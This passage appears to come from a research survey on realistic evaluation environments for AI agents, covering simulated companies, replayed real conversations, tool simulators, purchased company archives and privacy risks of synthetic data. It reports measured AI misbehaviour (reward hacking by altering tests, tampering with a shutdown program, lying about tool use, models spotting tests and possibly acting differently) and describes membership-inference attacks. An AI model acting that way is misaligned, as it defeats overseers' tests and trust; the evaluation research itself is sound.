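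The fourth stage produces the questions, such as what share of paying customers chose oat milk. Suppose the shop made 200 sales a day, or 2,800 in all. Of the 2,400 sales since Day 3, 100 were free staff drinks. Paying customers bought the other 2,300, and 575 of those were with oat milk, so the correct share is 25%. An agent that missed both the menu upgrade and the staff policy would divide 575 by all 2,800 sales and get 20.5%.

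Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies and 256 tasks this way. The companies are a coffee business in three sizes, a music shop, a bank, a logistics firm and an insurer, and the largest has about 1,400 tables. The researchers looked for 14 kinds of errors, using a program to check for nine of them. These nine included rows that refer to missing rows and events that don't recur as planned. The six smaller companies passed all nine checks. In the largest company, 0.2% of operations failed when they ran, and 34 of about 1,000 tables stayed empty.

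Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the other five kinds of error, which depend on what the event descriptions mean. In the six smaller companies, the programs violated 6.2% of the relationships between values that the descriptions required, for example by drawing two related columns independently. The rate was 17% in the largest company. In the smaller companies, 3.6% of operations produced something that contradicted their instructions or data, compared with 7.1% in the largest. Most of these contradictions were in documents with figures or codes that didn't match the tables. Event simulation therefore left almost no errors in the structure of the records, but some contradictions in their meaning remained.

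### Starting from a story instead

*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that plans a company's history from the top down. It starts with a short narrative, such as an internal newsletter or a list of changes to a product. A language model expands this into a company with up to 25 employees who work together, five to ten large projects, and five to ten tasks within each project. For each task, it then writes a daily diary entry that states who did what, what held them up and how they solved it. The emails come last and add detail to the diaries, but they must not change any fact that a question depends on.

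They decided against giving simulated employees goals and letting them interact freely, because the employees might wander off the subject and nobody would know the correct answers to questions about what the employees had done.

SynthCorp runs its events in date order, so a query can't use the milk column before Day 3. WinSyn expands a story whose ending is already fixed, so its project descriptions sometimes mention things that haven't happened yet, and further checks have to find and repair these errors. The story also gives each project a purpose, setbacks and an outcome, which are harder to get from a calendar of sales and policy changes. WinSyn's companies so far consist only of emails, so an agent can answer questions about them but can't enter a refund.

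### Where the correct answers come from

An evaluator who has only the finished emails and tables must work out the correct answers from them, and may make the same mistakes as the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case. One question about their largest coffee chain asked in part how many customers had bronze loyalty status on 21 August. On 26 August, the chain reassigned the loyalty levels and overwrote the old ones. The current table lists 880 bronze customers, but a separate history table shows 826 on 21 August.

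The first version of the reference answer was 880, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same figure in all 12 of its attempts. Other language models reviewed the reference answer, found the 26 August change in the hidden log and corrected the figure. Without the log, the match with a leading agent's answer would have seemed to confirm that 880 was correct.

A hidden record can also show whether the agent looked in the right places. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents in a company made with OrgForge. The company has 72 people, nine software systems and a log of 22,530 events over 60 days. One agent had to find out whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March. It said no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two language model judges gave the answer 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1, while the comparison with the log gave it 0. The judges had seen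 neither the correct answer nor the list of documents the agent had opened, so the case shows how much the record helps an evaluator. It does not show that language models are poor judges when they have the same information.

Evaluators particularly need such a record to check claims that something never happened. For example, an agent on the complaints desk may write that a customer has never complained before. In OrgForge, customers send an email only when something in the simulated firm gives them a reason to, and the log records each email. The evaluator can therefore check whether the claim is true, and can require the agent to search both the mailbox and the ticket system before making it.

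Only the hidden record has to be free of contradictions, so the visible documents can contradict each other, as they do in real firms. A colleague might note that the customer first wrote on 4 June. If the log contains the customer's email of 9 May, the evaluator knows that the note is wrong and can test whether the agent relies on it. In SynthCorp, 64% of the tasks involve a fact that is out of date in at least one document or catalogue entry.

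### Consistent but not realistic

A consistent record can still describe a firm that behaves strangely. One question in GroundEval was whether employees would have written a summary of an outside contact if three colleagues had not opened an incident that day. The incident was a fault in a data-streaming system, and the contact was about rules for who owns which code. The agent concluded that the two were unrelated. Flynt counts this as an error because the simulator's log links them. Flynt's answer is correct for the simulated firm, but an employee of a real firm might well have agreed with the agent.

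Sutradhar and colleagues write that they "do not explicitly account for statistical and pragmatic realism". Statistical realism concerns features such as email length, reply time and variety of style. Pragmatic realism concerns what people mean beyond their words. A reply of "sounds good" can commit the writer to a plan and end the discussion. Two of WinSyn's four companies start from real public documents, one from the payment company Stripe and one about the code editor VS Code. These documents make the companies' projects more plausible, but they don't make the invented emails resemble those of the people who did the work.

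Zhang and colleagues compared some of their data with real records. Their simulated bank has the same table layout as a real Czech bank that released about a million transactions from the 1990s. SynthCorp generated its own transactions without access to the real ones.

| Feature | Real bank | Simulated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions at weekends | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Amounts in round hundreds | 24.7% | 22.7% |
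| Transactions from the most active fifth of accounts | 37% | 29% |
| Daily account balances that add up | 100% | 92.3% |

Some features match well, but 44% of the simulated transactions would have to be of a different type to match the real mix. The comparison also exposed an inconsistency in the monthly payroll event, which calculated new balances from outdated ones even though the bank had passed all nine of the program's checks.

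The other companies have stranger features. In the largest coffee chain, 82% to 100% of each day's receipts from Day 8 onwards carry the time 06:00. At the insurer, customers pay all their premiums at 11:00, and 43% of the policies cost one of two amounts. Zhang and colleagues consider such values much less important than the structure of the data, because their tasks test whether an agent can find the right table and the right rule. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves when it believes its actions have real consequences can't ignore these values, because an agent that sees the same time on most or all of a day's receipts has good reason to suspect a test.

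These comparisons cover only numbers and dates in tables, and the real data came from public sources such as the Czech bank and a Brazilian online marketplace. They don't show whether the emails, documents and tables of a simulated company fit together as they would in a real one. The experiments with OrgForge compare its documents only with other generated documents, and those with WinSyn test how well agents answer questions about its emails.

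Like other invented environments, SynthCorp's companies can be used to compare agents but not to estimate their error rates at a real firm, because nobody has measured how often the difficulties in these tasks occur in real work. When agents could search the companies' files directly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 89% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 78%.

If a firm did supply such measurements, an event simulator could easily use them. At the synthetic complaints desk where earlier payments were three times too common, an evaluator who had written the cases one by one would have to rewrite many of them. With an event simulator, the evaluator could change one rate and rerun the simulation to produce new emails, refunds and staff notes consistent with it. But the evaluator has to know which rates to ask about. SynthCorp's companies had a realistic weekly rhythm, or a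 small group of especially active customers, only when the scenario specified one. To find out what else a scenario should specify, evaluators need to see real conversations and company archives.

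## Building from real conversations, code and company archives

An evaluator who obtains real material can keep some of it in the test and invent the rest, much like partial synthesis in official statistics. A test can keep a real user's messages and replace the reply, or keep a real codebase and invent the person who wants it changed. The choice affects how realistic the test is. It also affects who may run the test, because some real material is public and some never leaves whoever holds it.

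### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* replays real ChatGPT conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. It has five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, without names or account details, and deletes what followed.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
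3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. An AI grader checks each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies that contain a given kind is the forecast for it.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same kinds in live conversations, which shows how good the forecast was.

Suppose a user asked the old model how to descale a coffee machine, got an answer, and then asked which descaler is cheapest. If the program picks the second question, the new model sees both questions and the old model's first answer, then writes its own answer to the second. If it quotes a price and falsely claims to have looked it up, the grader counts this as a lie about tools.

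The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Deployment simulation keeps the user's messages, which are the private part, and replaces the model's reply. A statistical agency does nearly the opposite, replacing the values that could identify someone and keeping the rest. Keeping the real messages makes the test realistic, but only the organization that holds them can run it, and OpenAI publishes only totals.

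The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. OpenAI left out business customers, chats with attached files, and its coding agent Codex, so the main results provide little evidence about agents.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI compared the simulation with its Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It used each method to predict whether nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common at each of three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they had produced no failures in either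 model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

A much simpler forecast is that nothing will change. OpenAI had publicly registered the hypothesis that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this one, and the hypothesis failed. The test compared each forecast $p$ with $\theta$, the share of live replies that contained the misbehaviour:

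$$\text{loss}(p) = -\theta \ln p - (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when $p = \theta$, and a miss by a given factor costs more for a common misbehaviour than for a rare one. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66, far above the usual limit of 0.05). The rates below, per 100,000 replies, include its best and worst forecasts:

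| Misbehaviour | Previous model, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. But it predicted less than half the true rate of fabricated facts, which roughly cancelled the accuracy gained from the tool forecast. It also did badly on *calculator hacking*, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

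The simulation's forecast was more often more accurate than the old rate when the rate changed a lot. The forecast was closer to the new rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, so it would have to weigh the forecast against the old rate every time.

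OpenAI also finalised these predictions after the release, so no decision about the release could have relied on them. It registered its first predictions in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new ones on 20 April. The team first looked at the live results the next day, so it couldn't have adjusted the new predictions to fit them.

### Old conversations or an imperfect copy of the product

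A forecast can fail because users have started asking different things, or because the simulated product differs from the live one. To separate the two, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own live conversations. If $r(A \to B)$ is the rate of a misbehaviour when model $A$ answers openings from conversations with model $B$, and $r(A)$ is model $A$'s live rate, then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

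The left side is the total error. On the right, the first factor is the error from using old openings, and the second is the error from the imperfect copy of the product. For example, if the forecast is 4 per 100,000, the rate with GPT-5.4's own openings is 5, and the live rate is 20, then the factors are 0.8 and 0.25. The forecast is one-fifth of the live rate, and nearly all of that error comes from the imperfect copy.

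The largest real errors, including the one for calculator hacking, had the same cause. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main fault was running the simulation on different software from the live product, and it has since corrected this.

This suggests that people building test environments can use openings a few months old for rough forecasts, at least in chat, and should put more of their effort into the tools and software around the model. Neither newer openings nor better tools and software would help with very rare failures. OpenAI notes that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

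### How often the simulation looks like a test

Real openings also remove most signs of a test. OpenAI gave full transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. The figure was 98.9% to 100% for six groups of traditional tests, which included maths problems, coding tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive.

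The live and simulated rates should be close, because both sets contained real user messages and final replies written by GPT-5.2, so only the last reply could contain signs of a simulation. The traditional tests were easy to spot, mostly from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the live conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

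References to a test were also rare in GPT-5.2's reasoning while it was answering. They appeared in the reasoning for 0.018% of live replies and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of runs in the scenarios about deception and sabotage.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Suppose an evaluator replays the complaint about the leaking coffee machine with a new model, and the model searches for the customer's earlier emails. Someone may have since archived those emails or closed the ticket. An unreleased model could also damage the live mailbox.

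OpenAI therefore used a tool simulator and tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used Codex. GPT-5.5 took over sessions that had originally run with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- **The original transcript.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same reply, including errors such as a service that was down. This helps less when the new model takes a different route.
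- **The code as it stood on that date.** The simulator can run the agent's commands on an isolated copy and return the actual result.
- **Past tool replies.** A searchable collection from other sessions shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given a real opening followed by two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that OpenAI tested helped by itself, and the benefits added up.

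This win rate can't be compared with win rates for whole transcripts, because everything before the last turn was real and identical in both versions. The researchers had tuned both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds, which makes the result more convincing, but a judge stronger than GPT-5.4 might still have found differences.

An outside evaluator could have only some of these aids. The original transcript belongs to the developer or the firm and has no public substitute. Code is easier to get, because open-source projects publish their full history and anyone can restore the version from a given day. For past tool replies, the evaluator could open an account with the same help-desk software and record what it returns. These replies would have the right format but lack a particular firm's half-filled fields and odd abbreviations. The evaluator could have read-only access to public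 websites, but not to a firm's internal wiki.

So an outsider could reproduce OpenAI's set-up fairly closely when testing a coding agent on an open-source project. They would have little more than the format of the tool replies to work with for the complaints desk. OpenAI achieved 49.5% under unusually good conditions, because the sessions came from its own staff and it chose only sessions for which it had the complete code.

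### Real code in an invented scenario

Kissane and colleagues kept less of the original. They gave the auditor in Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated audits, a folder of real system prompts (the standing instructions for a product's model), tool definitions and codebases. The auditor could browse an index, pick what suited its scenario, and copy or adapt it, but the user and the conversation were still invented.

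The main scenarios were about *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task. A user asks the model to fix a bug so that a failing test passes, and tells it not to change the tests. But one of the tests is impossible to pass. The model reward hacks if it alters, deletes or weakens a test anyway, or makes the program return the expected value without fixing the bug. The judge didn't count cases in which the user had given permission or had demanded a pass by any means.

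Over 50 audits, the real materials raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Prompts and tool definitions without any code also helped substantially. In one scenario that was examined more closely, the judge flagged the audit as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

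Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. As with Petri 2.0, either the model's suspicion that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour, or too many signs of a test remained. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are being tested. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

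Real materials made little difference in a scenario whose task looked staged. In it, a coding agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it, and it has the access to tamper with the shutdown program. With real prompts, tools and code, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario around a detailed research project raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

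The team also tried to improve the auditor's invented user messages by showing it many real ones. In five tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the examples produced no substantial gain. OpenAI's simulation avoided this problem by keeping the real messages instead of asking a model to imitate them.

The experiment is more encouraging for outsiders than OpenAI's. One scenario used a real bug from Matplotlib, an open-source charting library, and anyone can download such code. Codebases less relevant to the scenario made the audits only slightly less realistic, though the auditor more often ignored them and invented its own.

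### Public chats in place of private ones

Real user messages are harder for outsiders to get than code, but some people have agreed to publish theirs. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. In a deployment simulation, Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with rates from live use.

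The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, OpenAI also made forecasts from recent private conversations. These were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for the forecasts from WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to learn whether a failure happens once in a thousand replies or once in a hundred thousand, but not to determine which of two models with similar failure rates is worse.

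WildChat's old conversations revealed one fault peculiar to a new model, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. It occurred about as often on those conversations as in live use, so an outsider could have found it using only the public data.

WildChat is a much weaker guide to agents. Its errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agent work, such as false claims of finished work and lies about tools. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of only 3.6-fold that Sheahan and Carroll report for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The 37-fold ratio refers to raw errors, so a few categories in which WildChat produced almost no cases may account for most of it. Forecasts for the six categories were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance in rare events, so the weakness is real even if 37 overstates it.

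The live rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve long agent tasks. Nobody has checked WildChat against an agent that works in mailboxes or codebases, and it would probably do worse there. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. They also don't include things like a ticket system that an agent would have to search or an earlier payment it might overlook.

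Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Most of the increase came from cases where a model conceals its uncertainty, for which the error roughly tripled.

The public chats may still be useful for ranking models. When GPT-5.4 judged replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, its ranking of 11 models agreed with a ranking from Petri's invented audits on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll can't say whether this means ordinary chats predict serious misconduct, or whether both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. Either way, the agreement doesn't show how often any model misbehaves.

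### A mailbox modelled on Enron

The best-known public archive of office email comes from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) used it as the model for a test mailbox that contains none of the original emails. They extracted recurring business themes from the archive, generated 65 new messages around them, and added linked calendar events, contacts and to-do lists. The best of eight models passed 33.5% of the 206 tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error.

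EmailBench keeps the real names, email addresses and job titles of Enron employees but invents their messages. Protecting these people would start with changing their names. Singh and colleagues warn that synthetic content is not anonymised data, and that readers should not treat the invented messages as statements by the people named.

The mailbox gains little realism in return. It has only 65 messages, so it is easy to search, and Summer Yue's agent had worked well in a small test inbox before it deleted mail from her real one. The mailbox also doesn't fully update when the agent acts. If an agent moves messages into folders and lists them again, the list still shows them as they were before the move. In one failed run, the agent sorted messages, started listing them again, created the same three folders a second time and continued until it reached its limit of 15 rounds. The unchanged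 list may have contributed to that failure.

An evaluator could instead use the original Enron emails, which have the length and untidiness of real correspondence. But they are more than twenty years old, and current models were probably trained on many of them. An agent given a mailbox of Enron traders' emails might well conclude that it is being tested.

### Buying the archives of dead companies

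Newer archives are now for sale. AI developers began looking for real company records in 2025, and firms that help start-ups close down now arrange the sales. One of them, SimpleClosure, had handled nearly 100 sales in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to an April 2026 Forbes report cited in Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. The captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of chat messages, work tickets and emails this way, according to an extract from the Forbes article in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

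By October the number of deals had passed 150. MIT Technology Review reported that one founder received about $25,000 for a start-up's code and expected around $15,000 more for its messages and documents, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

Larger archives cost more. Google agreed to pay $10 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, so Google would pay less than two cents per message. Brokers have also approached companies that are still in business. WIRED saw offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The start-up Warmly turned down up to $300,000 from the data company Mercor, as the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported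 in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026).

The buyers mostly want the archives for training. They build simulated workplaces, called *reinforcement-learning gyms*, where agents practise office tasks and receive rewards for success. These workplaces can also be used for testing. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* quotes Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock company for agents, as telling Forbes that "the noise in the real-world environments is required to accurately test models". Ansari has a commercial interest in this claim, and the evidence is limited. Newsroom America notes that by October no company had released a comparison of training on real archives with the alternatives.

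An evaluator could treat such an archive much as OpenAI treats a conversation. If the appliance firm went bankrupt and sold its records, the evaluator could restore the mailbox and ticket system as they stood on 4 June, remove everything later, and let an agent handle the complaint about the leak. The removed messages would show what the staff did next. The restored records would include the 9 May email and the €40 payment because both happened, and the evaluator wouldn't have to guess how often such complications occur at that firm.

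The archive would contain no working software, so the evaluator would still have to simulate the refund tool and the colleagues who answer questions. A firm that is about to fail may also be a poor sample of firms, because its last months of email may involve unpaid suppliers and departing staff. AI developers are the main customers for these archives, so a model may have trained on the records used to test it. The evaluator would need an archive that no developer has bought, and might have no way to check whether one has.

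A government institute and some university groups can afford prices in the tens of thousands of dollars. Consent is the more serious obstacle. The founder or the creditors decide on the sale, but employees and customers wrote the messages and never expected strangers to read them. The proceeds usually go to creditors and investors. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent, but that no US federal law forbids such sales. European law is stricter, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that a defunct company in Europe can't sell data it never had a right to.

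The Spirit sale shows that organised employees can obtain privacy protections when their employer's data is sold. The flight attendants' union objected in court, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google then agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. Google also promised to remove identifying details, to have the result reviewed by an independent assessor chosen together with the union, and never to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026.

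Employees of a small start-up rarely have a union to negotiate such terms for them. Even at Spirit, the protection depends on how well identifying details are removed. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, somebody finds a way to link the remaining details to people.

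## What a synthetic environment can reveal about the real one

Synthetic data fitted to real records usually reveal less about people than a company archive with the names deleted. But they have to resemble the real records to be useful, and some of what they preserve may be confidential. *Disclosure risk* is the chance that someone can learn a confidential fact about a person or organisation from released data.

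### Identity, attribute and membership

Suppose the appliance firm needs a staff directory for its synthetic complaints desk and fits one to the records of ten employees. Each number in this table is one employee's pay band, from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest).

| Team and age | Real employees | Synthetic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, 20s | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Complaints, 30s | 2 | 2 |
| Complaints, 50s | 3 | 3, 3 |
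| Warehouse, 20s | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse, 30s | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Warehouse, 50s | 2 | none |
| Finance, 20s | none | 1 |
| Finance, 30s | 2 | 3 |
| Finance, 50s | 3 | none |

*Identity disclosure* means matching a released record to a known person. If the firm had kept the real teams and ages and replaced only the pay bands, a colleague could find the record of the one finance employee in their fifties. When every value is artificial, no record belongs to a real person. *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute and Identification Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data* (Hu, 2018) therefore treats identity disclosure mainly as a risk of partial synthesis.

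*Attribute disclosure* means that someone infers a secret fact about a person. The synthetic directory lists two people in their fifties who work in complaints, both in pay band 3. The real workplace has one such person, who is also in pay band 3. A colleague who guesses that person's pay band from the synthetic directory will be right, even though neither synthetic record is a copy of the real one.

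*Membership disclosure* means learning that a person was in the source. This is harmless if the source is a list of all staff, but harmful if the firm took the ten records from employees who used its counselling service.

### Counting the people at risk

Raab, Nowok and Dibben recommend two measures in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (2026), and their software package synthpop calculates both. Both are defined for an outsider who knows certain facts about a person, called *keys*, and believes the synthetic file is real. Here the keys are team and age.

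*Replicated uniques* measures identity disclosure as the share of real people whose keys are unique in both the real and the synthetic file. Six of the ten real employees are alone in their row of the table. Three of these rows also contain exactly one synthetic employee: complaints staff in their thirties, warehouse staff in their twenties and finance staff in their thirties. Three of the ten real employees, or 30%, are therefore replicated uniques.

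For attribute disclosure, they use *DiSCO*, which stands for "disclosive in synthetic, correct in original". The outsider looks up each real employee's keys in the synthetic file:

1. Eight of the ten have at least one match. The warehouse and finance employees in their fifties have none.
2. For six of these eight, all the matches have the same pay band. The two complaints employees in their twenties drop out, because their matches are in bands 1 and 2.
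3. For four of these six, the band is correct. It is wrong for the finance employee in their thirties and for one of the two warehouse employees in their thirties.

DiSCO is therefore 40%. In general,

$$\text{DiSCO} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{t} d_{tq}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{tq} = s_q > 0]$$

Here $N$ is the number of real people, and $d_{tq}$ is the number of them with keys $q$ and secret value $t$. Among synthetic people, $s_{tq}$ is the number with keys $q$ and secret value $t$, and $s_q$ is the total number with keys $q$. The bracket equals 1 if all synthetic people with keys $q$ have the value $t$, and 0 otherwise.

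Raab and colleagues tried both measures on a Polish survey of 5,000 people, using sex, age, region and size of town as the keys. The keys were unique for 48% of the participants, and about 15% were replicated uniques in a synthetic version. In the real file, the keys determined the depression score of 53% of the participants. DiSCO was 9.5% for the synthetic version, so synthesis had removed most of this risk.

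A high DiSCO can also overstate the risk of disclosure. It was about 50% for a question about working abroad, but 95% of those apparent disclosures were the answer "no". Because 89% of participants had answered "no", anyone could have guessed that answer without the file.

Synthpop can delete replicated uniques, which are unique synthetic records that match a unique real one, before release. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) warns against a similar filter, which removes every synthetic record that is identical to a real one. If a plausible record never appears, however many records the generator draws, its absence reveals that it is in the real data. Nobody would notice a missing record in a single synthetic directory of ten people, but an outsider who could keep requesting new directories might.

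### An attacker with a prediction model

An outsider who knows twenty facts about someone will rarely find an exact match in a synthetic file, but a prediction model doesn't need one. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, assume that the attacker trains such a model on the synthetic data and applies it to what they know about real people. For a secret that falls into categories, each person gets the score

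$$r = \frac{g-b}{1-b}$$

where $g$ is the probability the model gives to the person's true category, and $b$ is the share of real people in that category. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than the overall shares, and 1 means that it was certain and right. RAPID is the share of people whose score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.3. If 60% of people are healthy and the model gives a healthy person an 85% chance of being healthy, the score is $0.25/0.4 = 0.625$, which counts as a risk. At 70%, the score would be 0.25, which doesn't. For amounts such as income, RAPID counts predictions within 10% of the truth.

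RAPID and DiSCO can differ widely. Both teams used synthpop to make synthetic versions of the Adult dataset, an extract from 1994 US census data, and treated whether a person earned more than $50,000 as secret. DiSCO was 2.1% and RAPID was 72%. Much of the gap comes from what each team assumed an attacker knew. For DiSCO, Raab and colleagues assumed the attacker knew a person's age, occupation, race and sex, while for RAPID, Templ and colleagues assumed the attacker knew nearly all the columns other than income.

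The 72% also overstates how much the synthetic file disclosed. Education and working hours predict income in any large sample of Americans, so a model trained on other people's data would flag many of the same individuals. In Templ and colleagues' simulations, RAPID was 25% even when the sensitive attribute had no built-in relation to the other columns. A custodian can estimate how much of the risk comes from being in the source data by leaving some real people out of the synthesis and comparing their scores with those of the people included. The RAPID software supports this comparison.

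### Why distance is a poor safety check

Many commercial products and research papers rely on a simpler check, the *distance to closest record*. The custodian measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real record in the source, then does the same for real records that the generator never saw. The synthetic file passes if its distances, usually compared at the 5th percentile, are at least as large as those of the unseen real records.

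*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compares this check with *membership inference attacks*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person was in the source. The paper's attacker trains 1,000 generators on similar data, including the person's record for half of them. A classifier learns how the outputs differ, and the researchers test it on new synthetic files. An AUROC of 0.5 again means the classifier does no better than guessing.

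Researchers combined three generators with three datasets and attacked the 100 records in each combination that seemed most vulnerable. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic file passed the distance check. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for many records and exceeded 0.8 for some. In one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 people in the source, and the AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. A file's average distance from the source didn't indicate who was vulnerable.

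One record in the Adult dataset illustrates the failure. It belongs to the only person whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". One type of generator produced this value in 92% of cases when it had trained on that person's record, and never when it hadn't, so anyone who saw the value could conclude that the person was in the source data. But the distance adds up differences across all columns, so one revealing value hardly affects it. The synthetic records with this value weren't the closest to the real person. On the complaints desk, the revealing value might be a discontinued machine that only one customer still owns.

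These attacks assume a well-informed outsider who has similar data and can run the same kind of generator. They measure something close to the worst case, which a custodian needs to know before a release it can't undo.

### Planting sentences in the source

Emails have no columns to compare, so auditors of generated text plant sentences in the source and test whether the output reveals them. Security researchers call these planted sentences *canaries*.

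In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. For each source, they prepared 1,000 test records, called canaries, and inserted about half of them into the training data, 12 times each. The model then generated as many synthetic texts as the source contained. An attacker who saw only these texts could distinguish the inserted canaries from the others with an AUROC of up to 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. With access to the model itself, the attacker scored at least 0.91. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the texts as from the model.

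The synthetic texts revealed whether canaries had been in the source without copying long passages from them. In a related test with 50-word canaries, eight-word sequences from a canary almost never appeared in the synthetic reviews. The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words, which became slightly more common when the canary had been in the source. Attacks that looked for similar whole texts scored only about 0.60, so a custodian who searched the output for copied sentences would have missed most of the leak.

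Canaries with strange wording were easier to detect from the model but harder to detect from the synthetic texts, because a model that writes film reviews is unlikely to repeat nonsense. An audit of the synthetic texts that uses random strings as canaries may therefore miss a leak that ordinary sentences would have revealed.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) audited the privacy of synthetic office email in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. At Google, they added 3,000 planted test texts, called canaries, to the Enron archive and fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the result. The model then wrote 100,000 emails. To simulate an attack, they trained a second model on these emails and measured how much more probable each canary became. The table gives the share of canaries the attack detected while wrongly flagging 1% of canaries that were not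 in the first model's training data. Random guessing would detect 1%.

| Type of canary | 10 copies in the source | 3 copies in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Invented office emails, ordinary wording | 17.2% | 2.8% |
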